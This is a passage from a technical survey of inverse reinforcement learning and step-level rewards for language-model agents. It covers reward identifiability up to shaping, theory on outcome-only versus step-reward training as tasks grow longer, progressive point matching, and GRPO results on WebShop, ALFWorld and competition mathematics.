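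The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions. Cao and colleagues also show that the same freedom in choosing a reward remains in tasks of fixed length, where rewards can depend on the step number. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as a robot's joint angles. Compatible rewards still differ only by shaping, except that they can also differ arbitrarily in situations that a soft-optimal expert reaches with probability zero.

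Their paper also includes a result for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the inferred weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, but only for combinations of weights that affect behaviour. If a combination of features amounts to pure shaping, its weight stays undetermined however many demonstrations there are.

### When the state is the whole history

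The ambiguity is especially large for language-model agents, because their state is the whole history of the task. Take an environment that always gives the same reply to the same history, and set γ to 1. Adding the formula for r over a complete trajectory makes the v terms cancel, as they did in the SFT derivation:

Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) = v(start) + β Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The sum of log-probabilities along a trajectory is the log of the probability that the expert makes that whole sequence of choices. Demonstrations therefore determine the return of every trajectory up to one unknown constant per task, v(start).

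They fix nothing beyond these totals. Suppose two step rewards, r₁ and r₂, give the same total on every complete trajectory. Let d = r₁ − r₂, and let D(s) be the sum of d along the path from the start of the task to history s. Only one path leads to each history, so D(s) has a single value. One further action changes it by

D(s′) − D(s) = d(s,a)

D is zero at the start and, because the totals are equal, at the end of every trajectory. So d is a shaping term with v = −D, which means that any two step rewards with equal totals differ only by shaping. If the totals differ by a constant for each task, v(start) accounts for that constant.

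The same algebra applies to a road map, but there all routes through a junction share one value of v, whereas each unfinished history in a history tree has its own. A single trajectory of T steps therefore has T − 1 free values, enough to divide the total among its steps in any way. The division along one trajectory constrains that along another only over their shared opening steps.

Outcome labels leave the same freedom in choosing step rewards. They give the total for each trajectory directly, and any step rewards that add up to the right totals fit. If a precise search followed by the right purchase scores 1, the two steps could earn (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (−4, 5). Comparisons between whole trajectories don't determine the division either. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists the constraint that each common type of feedback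 places on the reward, and a preference between two trajectories constrains only their total rewards. Combining demonstrations, scores and comparisons narrows down the totals but not how they are divided among the steps.

When an IRL method outputs one particular step reward, how the reward is divided among steps therefore depends on something other than the demonstrations and outcomes, such as the method's formula, its starting point or the way its neural network generalises. The step reward can still be useful, but good results from training on it are no evidence that it matches what the expert valued at each step.

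When the environment's replies vary, the total reward for a single trajectory is also uncertain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive an extra term for each reply, equal to the value v of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. This term measures luck, and it depends on v, which is unknown. Suppose a search is equally likely to open a well-sorted or a badly sorted results page, and v is 3 for the well-sorted page and −3 for the badly sorted one. The average is zero, so the reward for searching doesn't change. But the reward for buying rises by 3 on the well-sorted page and falls by 3 on the badly sorted one. The totals for two attempts with the same actions can therefore end up 6 points further apart or closer together. The extra term averages to zero over many attempts, so the difference in expected return between any two policies stays fixed.

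### Three rewards for the same shopper

For example, a shopping expert with β = 1 might search precisely with probability 0.8. The expert buys the right sneakers with probability 0.9 after a precise search and 0.5 after a vague one. With v(start) set to zero, the inferred return of each attempt is the log of its probability.

| Attempt | Expert's probability | Inferred return | Store's score |
|---|---|---|---|
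| Precise search, right purchase | 0.72 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Precise search, wrong purchase | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0 |
| Vague search, right purchase | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1 |
| Vague search, wrong purchase | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |

After a vague search, the right and wrong purchases have the same inferred return, because the expert makes them equally often. The inferred reward reflects how the expert behaves, not whether the purchase succeeds. Here it conflicts with the store's scores, so no step reward can fit both the demonstrations and the scores. An agent trained on the inferred reward alone would not learn to prefer the right sneakers after a vague search.

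Each return can still be split between the two steps in any number of ways. The table below shows three step rewards that fit the expert perfectly. "Log-probabilities" sets v to zero on both results pages. "All on the purchase" sets v to −0.22 on the page after a precise search and −1.61 on the page after a vague one. "Large potentials" sets v to −5 and −10 on those same pages, respectively.

| Step | Log-probabilities | All on the purchase | Large potentials |
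|---|---|---|---|
| Precise search | −0.22 | 0 | 4.78 |
| Right purchase after it | −0.11 | −0.33 | −5.11 |
| Wrong purchase after it | −2.30 | −2.53 | −7.30 |
| Vague search | −1.61 | 0 | 8.39 |
| Either purchase after it | −0.69 | −2.30 | −10.69 |

For the precise search and right purchase, the three divisions are (−0.22, −0.11), (0, −0.33) and (4.78, −5.11). Each adds up to −0.33, but they score the first step very differently. The precise search scores higher with log-probabilities, the searches score the same when the whole total is on the purchase, and the vague search scores much higher with large potentials. Unlimited further demonstrations from this expert in this store would fit all three divisions equally well.

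### What survives, and when the ambiguity does harm

The soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the same for every compatible reward because it equals β log π(a|s). In the large-potentials column, the precise search has a reward of 4.78 and leads to a page with a value of −5, so its action value is −0.22. The vague search has a reward of 8.39 and leads to a page with a value of −10, so its action value is −1.61. The precise search's action value is higher by 1.39 under all three rewards. Compatible rewards therefore rank the actions within a state the same way, as long as the ranking uses action values or advantages and not the raw step rewards.

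The agent's own advantages are also the same under all three rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that shaping terms don't change any policy's advantages. Suppose an untrained agent picks every action with probability 0.5. With any of the three rewards, its action value is −1.43 for the precise search and −2.30 for the vague one, so the advantages are +0.44 and −0.44. A policy gradient with exact advantages would push the agent in the same direction with each reward.

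GRPO removes more of the ambiguity when it uses inferred returns in place of outcome scores. Subtracting the group mean cancels the unknown constant for the task, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the unknown scale.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for the three standard models of expert behaviour. The ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but the reward isn't guaranteed to work in a new one.

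Suppose the store starts correcting vague queries, so both searches now open the page that used to follow a precise one, and the reward for a purchase depends only on that page. With the log-probability reward, a soft-optimal agent would still search precisely 80% of the time. With all the reward on the purchase, it would do so 50% of the time, because both searches lead to the same page and neither earns a reward itself. With large potentials, the figure would be 3%. All three rewards produced the same behavior in the old store, but they produce different behavior in the new one because r(s,a) includes an average over next states that was computed from the old store's transitions.

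Short-sighted training does harm even when the environment stays the same. The later penalty for a vague search cancels its large bonus only if the agent counts that penalty in full. An untrained agent that considers only the immediate reward would get 8.39 for a vague search and 4.78 for a precise one, so it would learn to search vaguely. Strong enough discounting has the same effect. In this example, the agent initially prefers vague searches at any training discount factor below about 0.8, even though the rewards were calculated without discounting.

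Comparing scores across states is also unreliable. Suppose an engineer must choose the more promising of two unfinished attempts, one on the page after a precise search and the other on the page after a vague search. Both pages have a value of 0 in one column of the table, but in another their values are −5 and −10 respectively, and some other choice of v would favour the vague search. In a deterministic environment, the reward earned so far plus the value of the current state is a more reliable score, because the arbitrary part cancels. The choice of v also affects judgements of single steps, such as finding where a failed attempt went wrong. In this example, the right purchase after a precise search has a reward of −5.11, which could be mistaken for a sign of a serious error.

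Given these results, a fair comparison with outcome-only training should test whether inferred step rewards make advantages easier to estimate accurately, or carry information from the demonstrations that the final scores lack. Outcome scores for every possible trajectory would also determine every advantage, but in practice an agent has only a limited number of noisy attempts.

### More experts and more environments

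Observing the same expert in the store that corrects vague queries would also be a useful experiment. If the expert still wrote precise queries 80% of the time there, the expert must value precision for its own sake. If the figure fell to 50%, the expert must have valued precision only for the results page it produced.

Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose two soft-optimal experts have the same reward but different environments or discount factors. Each satisfies the earlier formula with its own state values, so equating the two expressions for r gives one equation per state-action pair, with two unknown values per state. If the environments or discount factors differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

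In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for whether demonstrations from multiple experts are enough to identify the reward. For n states, the test uses a set of equations with 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. They also warn that small errors in the estimated environment can make this count misleading.

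Experts with different discount factors can separate present from future rewards within a single store. Suppose a patient expert with γ = 1 searches precisely 80% of the time, while an impatient one with γ = 0.5 does so 60% of the time. Let x be the extra immediate reward for a precise search and y the extra value of the page it opens. The log-odds of the two experts give

x + y = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39  
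x + 0.5y = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

so y is 1.96 and x is −0.58. The precise search costs a little more effort and leads to a much better page. A single expert could not have shown this.

But even here, one constant for both searches and another for all the purchases remain undetermined, because the states form a history tree. When only the discount factors differ, the test of Rolland and colleagues compares the states that different actions lead to from the same starting point. In a deterministic environment, these comparisons must link all the states together, but in a history tree they link only histories that differ in their last step. Another result, from Cao and colleagues, covers rewards that don't change over time in tasks of fixed length. It requires every state to be reachable after the same number of steps, which is impossible when the states are histories of different lengths.

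Amin and Singh show that a researcher who can choose the environments freely can recover a state-based reward, apart from its units, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. This would be hard to arrange for language-model agents, because the theorems assume that the experts face the same states, and two stores with different pages produce different histories from the first reply onwards. Combining what the experts reveal in each store would require a reward model that recognises similar situations in both, and the inferred reward would then depend partly on which situations the model treats as similar.

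Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather or a stock market might. A task instruction is a simple case, since it stays the same throughout. Demonstrations cannot show whether completing one instruction is worth more in total than completing another. This is the constant v(start) again, and it does not affect how an agent should carry out either task.

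### Restrictions and robust choices

Another approach is to rule out some of the candidates in advance. Kang describes a method from econometrics, due to Magnac and Thesmar, in which one action in every state has a known reward of zero. For an agent, this "anchor" could be giving up, which ends the task. With γ = 1 and β = 1, the action value of giving up is then zero, and the value of any state is

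V(s) = −log π(give up|s)

If the expert gives up 1% of the time on one page and 10% of the time on another, the pages have values V of 4.61 and 2.30. Once V is known everywhere, the formula gives the reward for every step. The method requires the known zero to be correct, and expert demonstrations may contain very few cases of giving up. Accurately valuing a state where the expert gives up once in a thousand attempts would take many thousands of demonstrations.

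Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features also helps identify it, and Rolland and colleagues extend their test to this case. A feature such as "the item is under the price limit" has the same weight wherever it appears, so its weight can't be adjusted to add a separate potential for each history. Using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify but increases the chance of leaving out something the expert cared about.

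Lazzati and Metelli leave all the compatible rewards in play and choose the decision that does best if the worst of them is true:

minimise over x the largest loss L(r,x) among all compatible rewards r

The usual practice is instead to pick one compatible reward arbitrarily and treat it as correct. The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how informative the data is for a particular purpose. In the deterministic shopping task, this loss is zero for comparing two complete attempts, because every compatible reward gives the same difference between them.

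The answer is much less useful for scoring a single step. Suppose the rewards for an attempt's two steps add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1. Either step could have earned anything in that range, so the safest estimate is 0.5, which could be off by as much as 0.5. Without limits on the step rewards, the possible error is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the best robust choice can have an unacceptable worst case. The only options then are to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

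### Experts who don't fit the model

Everything so far assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, with a known β and a known discount factor. The shopper who buys the wrong sneakers half the time after a vague search may be unable to tell the two pairs apart on a crowded page. A soft-optimal model cannot represent this confusion, so it counts the mistakes as evidence that the shopper likes both pairs equally.

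Skalse and Abate compare three standard models of how an expert chooses actions. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A soft-optimal expert chooses with some randomness, and accounts for the randomness of its later choices when it values each action. A Boltzmann-rational expert also chooses with some randomness, but values each action as if all its later choices would be perfect. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. A method that assumes a soft-optimal driver would wrongly infer that the route with a road to itself is better than each of the others by log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69.

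The standard models are robust to some errors of this kind but very sensitive to others. Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong description of how the environment responds, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In the formula for r, the discount factor multiplies v(s′), so when v is large, a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in r.

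Suppose the shopping expert doesn't discount, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.9 and chooses a reward with v = 20 for the page after a vague search and v = 0 for the page after a precise one. The reward then subtracts 18 for entering the vague page when it should subtract 20. This raises the return of every attempt with a vague search by 2, from −2.30 to −0.30. The expert's favourite attempt, a precise search followed by the right purchase, stays at −0.33, so a vague search followed by either purchase now scores slightly higher.

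Demonstrations filtered for success break the model in another way. Developers often keep only the expert attempts that completed the task, which changes the apparent probability of each action:

π_kept(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(success after a in s) / P(success from s)

The shopping expert succeeds in 82% of its attempts. Keeping only the successful attempts raises the share of precise searches from 80% to 88% and removes all wrong purchases. No finite reward makes a soft-optimal expert avoid an action completely, so the inferred penalty for a wrong purchase depends on how the method handles actions missing from the data. Because filtering uses the outcome scores, it does correct one fault of the original data, and right purchases now score higher than wrong ones after a vague search.

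Filtering for success also distorts how the environment appears to behave. Suppose a search opens a good or a bad results page with equal chance, and the expert succeeds 90% of the time from the good page and 10% from the bad one. In the filtered data, 90% of the searches lead to the good page, so searching looks much more reliable than it is. An IRL method that estimates the environment from these records would start from the kind of error that Skalse and Abate found so damaging.

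## Theory and controlled tests of step rewards as tasks grow longer

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so step rewards can help only by making advantages easier to estimate or by adding information missing from the final scores. Two theoretical results seem to disagree about how much step rewards can help. In one, outcomes are nearly as informative as step labels, while in the other, training on outcomes becomes exponentially harder as tasks get longer.

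### What outcome data can reveal

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed set of N attempts, each with H steps and a total score between 0 and 1. All the attempts come from one policy, π₀. Their method uses half of the data to find a step reward r̂ whose totals match the scores, by minimising

Σ over attempts of (Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ) − score)²

It then labels the steps in the other half with r̂ and hands them to any standard algorithm that learns from step rewards.

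Let J(π) be the expected true score of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its expected total under r̂. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C(π) · log(|R|/δ) / N)

where c is a constant and R is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage condition is that C(π) isn't too large:

C(π) = the largest ratio ρ_π(s,a) / ρ_π₀(s,a) over all steps, states and actions

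Here ρ is the undiscounted occupancy measure. If π often does something that π₀ rarely did, C(π) is large and the data gives little information about π.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of attempts in the bound grows as H³ × C, so doubling the task length H multiplies it by eight. In the worst case, algorithms that see the true step rewards also need a number of attempts proportional to C. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, apart from polynomial factors in H.

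This is surprising because total scores don't determine the individual step rewards, since an error of +5 on one step could cancel an error of −5 on the next. The proof relies on states that many attempts share. Suppose half the attempts reach one of these states with an accumulated error of +5 and the other half with −5. What happens next doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so no later error could cancel both, and many totals would be noticeably wrong. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same along every common route to a state. This makes the remaining error close to potential shaping, which does no harm.

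The argument weakens when attempts share few states. Suppose a task has 24 steps with two actions at each, and both actions lead to the same next state. If π₀ chooses at random, a policy that always takes the first action is twice as likely as π₀ to visit each of its state-action pairs, so C = 2. If the state is instead the whole history, π₀ follows that policy's path with probability 1/2²⁴, so C is about 16.8 million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage becomes coverage of whole trajectories when the state is all the text so far. The guarantee is useful for a language-model agent only if a state much smaller than the history, such as the current page and the contents of the basket, captures everything that matters for later steps.

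The same paper settles which quantity can safely serve as a step reward. For any policy μ with advantages A^μ,

E_π[Σₜ A^μ(sₜ,aₜ)] = J(π) − J(μ)

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true score. Maximising the sum of action values doesn't guarantee this, and Jia and colleagues construct a task where an agent that does so ends up at least 1/3 below the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

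Those results assume a fixed dataset, but in outcome-only training the agent gathers its own attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this case whose required number of attempts is also proportional to H³, under a related coverage condition. The algorithm must estimate rewards and action values together, because an agent that fits the reward first can get stuck collecting uninformative attempts. They also prove that the near-equivalence has exceptions. In one family of two-step tasks with d unknown reward parameters, an agent that sees both step rewards needs roughly d² attempts, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d.

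### What a policy gradient extracts

Outcome-only training of language models usually uses policy gradients rather than algorithms like these. Policy gradients average over recent attempts and then discard them. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) calculated how noisy that average is. In their model, a task has n subproblems, and the agent solves each with probability p once it has solved that subproblem's prerequisites. They measure the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average of the gradient estimate divided by its standard deviation across attempts.

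Let Bₜ be 1 if the agent solves subproblem t and 0 otherwise, and let xₜ be the gradient of log π at that step, measured along one direction. With an all-or-nothing score, one attempt gives the estimate

(B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The first factor is zero unless the agent solves everything, which happens with probability pⁿ. The average of the estimate and the average of its square are therefore both proportional to pⁿ, which makes the standard deviation proportional to p^(n/2). The signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to pⁿ / p^(n/2) = p^(n/2). The average and the standard deviation also contain powers of n, which cancel in the ratio.

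Averaging over m attempts multiplies the ratio by √m, so the number of attempts needed for a given ratio grows as p^(−n). With p = 0.8, p^(−n) is about 6 for 8 subproblems, 36 for 16 and 212 for 24. Subtracting the group's mean score, as GRPO does, doesn't change this growth rate.

Fu, Frans and colleagues compare this with two forms of partial credit. One gives every step in an attempt a reward equal to the fraction of subproblems solved. The other rewards each turn only for its own subproblem, so chance successes or failures on other turns don't affect its gradient.

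| Reward | Attempts needed for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio | Change from n = 8 to n = 24 at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing score | grow as p^(−n) | about 36 times as many |
| Share solved, given to the whole attempt | grow as n | 3 times as many |
| Credit per turn, each subproblem needs the one before | stay constant | no change |
| Credit per turn, independent subproblems | shrink as 1/n | a third as many |

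The third row is slightly too favorable because it describes the gradient as a whole. When each subproblem depends on the previous one, an agent with p = 0.8 solves about four of 24 before its first failure and attempts the last one in fewer than 1% of its rollouts. Step rewards give it a strong signal about the early subproblems but almost none about the late ones until it gets better at the early ones.

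Other theoretical analyses give similar growth rates. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) studies a model that must choose correctly among k options at each of N positions. The paper shows that the number of reward checks grows as kᴺ in the worst case with outcome rewards, but as N × k with step rewards. For 24 two-way choices, these factors are 16.8 million and 48. Supervised training beforehand reduces the step-reward factor from N × k to N.

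The gradient can vanish even when success isn't rare. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses an untrained model that reaches the right final answer by luck with probability about 1/d, where d is the number of choices per step. Beyond a certain task length, the gradient still shrinks exponentially, because a lucky answer gives almost no information about the steps before it.

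*LongRLVR* (2026) proves a related result for models that must find several pieces of evidence in a long document. If only the complete set earns a reward, choosing a relevant passage affects the reward only when the model has chosen all the others. With five passages and an independent 30% chance of finding each, the model finds the other four in 0.8% of attempts. Rewarding each passage separately removes this dependence. The proof covers GRPO as well as the basic policy gradient.

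### Why both results hold

"Step reward" means different things in the two papers. In Jia and colleagues' paper, the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, and step labels give those rewards individually. In an all-or-nothing task, every step earns 0 except a successful last step, which earns 1, so the step labels add no information beyond the final score. In Fu, Frans and colleagues' paper, step rewards identify which subproblems the agent solved, which a final score of 0 doesn't show.

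The ratio C in the coverage condition also becomes large in exactly the tasks where the gradient is weak. A perfect agent always reaches the state in which all 24 subproblems are solved, while an agent with p = 0.8 reaches it in 0.47% of attempts. C is therefore at least 212, the same factor as before. If the score were the number of subproblems solved, it would be a sum of informative step rewards, and growth could then be polynomial. The second row of the table shows polynomial growth even for a plain policy gradient.

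The learning method also matters. Suppose a shopping score counts good choices, and the data holds three attempts: a precise search with the right purchase (2), a precise search with the wrong purchase (1) and a vague search with the right purchase (1). Fitting step rewards to these totals shows that a precise search is worth 1 more than a vague one, and the right purchase 1 more than the wrong one. A policy gradient that subtracts the mean score gives the second attempt −0.33, which pushes down the probability of its precise search as well as its wrong purchase. Such errors average out over many attempts, but the fit needed only three because the reward model treated the right purchase as the same choice after either search. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice between outcome and step training probably reflects such limitations of algorithms.

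### Rewards from a reference solution

The partial credit in the calculation requires someone to know what the subproblems are. Progressive point matching, the method that Fu, Frans and colleagues propose, takes them from a single reference solution to each task:

1. A language model reads the reference solution and lists its intermediate results, usually six to twelve, ending with the final answer. It also records which results depend on which.
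2. The agent attempts the task, and the method cuts the attempt into segments. These are turns if the task has them, and otherwise four equal parts of the token budget.
3. At the end of each segment, a judge counts how many of the listed results the attempt has reached so far. The judge is a second language model, or a simple program if the results are easy to check.
4. The segment's reward is the increase in that count.
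5. GRPO turns the segment rewards into advantages, so tokens in different segments can receive different credit.

Simply counting the results reached would penalize good shortcuts. Suppose the reference has nine results, including the final answer. A solution that reaches the answer through only three of the others would score 4, while a failed attempt that reaches everything except the answer would score 8. The method therefore also counts a result as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it. The final answer depends on all the other results, so any solution that reaches it scores 9.

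Fu, Frans and colleagues prove that if some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies under point matching are exactly the best policies under the outcome reward. The condition is important because point matching, unlike potential shaping, lets failed attempts keep their partial credit. Suppose the best available agent solves a task 60% of the time, reaching all nine results when it succeeds and two when it fails. Its average reward is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, less than the 8 earned by an agent that always reaches every result except the answer.

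Point matching builds a step reward from a demonstration without IRL. It doesn't assume that the expert's choices were optimal or compare them with alternatives. A language model lists the results that count as progress, so the reward depends on that model's knowledge as well as on the demonstration.

The judge may be a weak point. To choose its instructions, Fu, Frans and colleagues gave the agent increasingly long portions of reference solutions and measured how often it could finish from there. A good progress score should rise with that success rate. The rank correlation between the judge's score and the success rate was 0.856 with the chosen instructions and 0.768 with a standard grading prompt.

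### Tests at different task lengths

The cleanest tests use two tasks whose subproblems a program can check. In the first, an agent solves n separate arithmetic puzzles. In the second, it applies n operations to a matrix, each starting from the previous result. On both tasks, the agent learned faster from turn-level rewards than from the all-or-nothing score, and the advantage grew with n. The advantage grew more slowly on the matrix task, as the theory predicts.

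GSM-Infinite is closer to ordinary reasoning. It generates word problems that need a chosen number of operations, n, and include irrelevant facts. Fu, Frans and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens for each method and length. They also compared several other methods that use a reference solution or a judge. Verifree rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable. Self-distillation trains the model to match a copy of itself that has the solution in its prompt. The step-correctness judge scores whether each segment is logically sound, whether or not it makes progress.

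| Method | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Step-correctness judge | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Self-distillation | 0.283 | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| Verifree | 0.828 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| Point matching, whole attempt | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Point matching, by segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

On the shortest problems, segment rewards did slightly worse than outcomes alone. At n = 16 their success rate was about five times as high, and at n = 24 about twice as high. The two versions of point matching use the same reference solutions and differ only in how they assign credit, so comparing them helps explain these results. At n = 16, most of the gain came from partial credit for the whole attempt, which raised success from 0.084 to 0.334. Assigning the credit to segments added another 0.08. At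 n = 24, partial credit for the whole attempt did not improve success, and only segment rewards produced a gain.

Training with the step-correctness judge did worse than training on outcomes alone at every length, even though it also included the outcome reward. One reason may be that a correct deduction can be irrelevant to the question. But the judge was also given each segment without the ones before it, so the result doesn't separate the effect of rewarding correctness from the effect of missing context.

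Two ablations at n = 24 weaken the case for the step reward itself. The main runs added the outcome reward to every segment's reward, and without it success fell from 0.191 to 0.063, barely above the starting model. Fu, Frans and colleagues found that the outcome reward helps the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit. The main runs also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division restored, point matching scored 0.071, below the 0.091 for outcome-only GRPO. No outcome-only run omitted the division, so some of the advantage may come from how training scales the rewards.

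### Results on real mathematics

The gains were smaller and less consistent on competition mathematics. Fu, Frans and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with reference solutions written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. On AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025, the model solved 53.5% of problems on a single attempt after training with point matching, 56.0% after training with GRPO, and 51.0% before either. Point matching scored higher than GRPO on HMMT25, another competition (37.9% to 35.4%), and on held-out problems from the training collection (45.9% to 44.1%).

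SFT on the same reference solutions reduced the AIME25 score from 0.510 to 0.098. The solutions were short write-ups without the long reasoning that the model normally produces, so SFT taught it to skip that reasoning. Point matching avoided this problem because it used the write-ups only to score the model's own reasoning. This is one way a reward can get more out of a demonstration than copying does, but SFT on full records of an expert's work might have done much better.

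The clearest case for step rewards comes from problems that the starting model almost never solves. Fu, Frans and colleagues selected 382 problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO had almost no successes to learn from, and its success rate stayed at 0.4%. Point matching reached 3.5% when trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and tested with about 16,000. It solved 14.8% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 2.3% for GRPO. The point-matching runs used no outcome reward, so the step rewards were enough by themselves. Requiring the model to reach the results in the reference solution's order cut the success rate to 0.04%, which suggests that closely imitating the reference would have helped little here.

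### Why a learned reward could beat copying

It isn't obvious that training on a reward learned from demonstrations should ever beat SFT on the same ones. Processing data can't add information to it, so neither the reward model nor the agent's own rollouts scored by that model contain more information about the expert than the demonstrations do.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions, learning a reward first has no advantage over training the policy directly. They work mainly with preference data, which records which of two responses people preferred. If every candidate reward is the sum of log π over a response for some candidate policy π, then fitting a reward to the data and training a soft-optimal policy on it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. They prove a similar result for demonstrations using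 a version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to favour the expert's text over its own. With a linear loss, the part of the update that pushes the model away from its own text averages to zero, leaving only the SFT update.

They argue that learned rewards help in practice because a reward can be much simpler than the policy it leads to. In a maze, the reward depends only on the exit and the walls, while the policy must give the right direction at every junction. A few examples may therefore be enough to learn the reward but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then works out the directions, using more computation instead of more data. In effect, this approach searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while SFT searches among all policies.

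Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to summarise text, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both. Models trained on fresh samples ranked by a learned reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than models trained directly on the preferences. Using nearly three times as many prompts for the fresh samples barely helped, which is evidence against the extra samples themselves causing the improvement. A reward model much smaller than the policy ranked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, as expected if judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

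They then looked for cases where the advantage should disappear. Writing a two-word summary is hardly more complex than judging one, and the learned reward added at most about one point there. It added nothing when summaries were scored by word overlap with a particular human summary, because judging by that score requires the human summary itself, which could simply be copied out as the answer.

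This supports learning a reward, but not necessarily one for each step. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward forced to be a sum of token scores from a policy predicted held-out preferences less accurately than a single score for the whole summary. They argue that such token scores behave like action values, which are as hard to learn as the policy because they already contain the solution to the planning problem. Their argument gives more support to inferring a simple reward and leaving the planning to reinforcement learning than to inferring an action value for each turn.

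Preferences also include rejected responses, which demonstrations lack, so the size of the gain may not carry over to IRL. Swamy and colleagues expect the benefit to be larger in agent tasks that need long-range planning, but their experiments cover only summaries.

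## Outcome-only training and step credit computed from outcomes

Rewards inferred from demonstrations compete with methods that need no expert. The simplest is outcome-only training, which does better on agent tasks than the theory of long tasks might suggest. Several methods that use final scores to assign credit to individual steps are even stronger alternatives.

### Results on agent tasks

Most of the recent head-to-head studies use WebShop and ALFWorld. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. The agent must find objects by exploring and has up to 50 turns. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, trained small open models on both benchmarks. With GRPO, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.1% to 72.8% on ALFWorld and from 5.2% to 56.8% on WebShop.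 Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much larger model from 2025 with no training on these tasks, scored 60.3% on ALFWorld and 35.9% on WebShop.

GRPO achieved this even though it learned almost nothing from most early attempts. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the first training iteration, in which the agent attempted each of 16 tasks eight times. All eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks. The few remaining tasks were enough to start the learning.

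GRPO's results vary a lot between studies, even when they use the same benchmark and starting model. The table includes two more studies, *SHARPO* (2026) and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The ± figures show the spread between runs.

| Study | Model size | ALFWorld success, GRPO | WebShop success, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 72.8% ± 3.6 | 56.8% ± 3.8 |
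| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 66.3% | 59.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 7 billion | 77.6% ± 5.2 | 66.1% ± 3.7 |
| *SHARPO* | 7 billion | 70.6% ± 7.8 | 66.2% ± 1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | not tested | 80.1% ± 1.7 |

Liu and colleagues report each run's best validation score, which may partly explain their higher figure. The 14-point gap on WebShop is larger than most gains claimed for step credit, so a step-credit method should be compared with an outcome-only run from the same study.

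There is less evidence from longer software tasks, and it is less favourable to outcome-only training. Li and colleagues' GRPO run on real bug reports barely improved the model, and DeepSeek-R1, the best-known success of that method, gained little on software engineering.

### DeepSeek-R1 and process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO and without SFT. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

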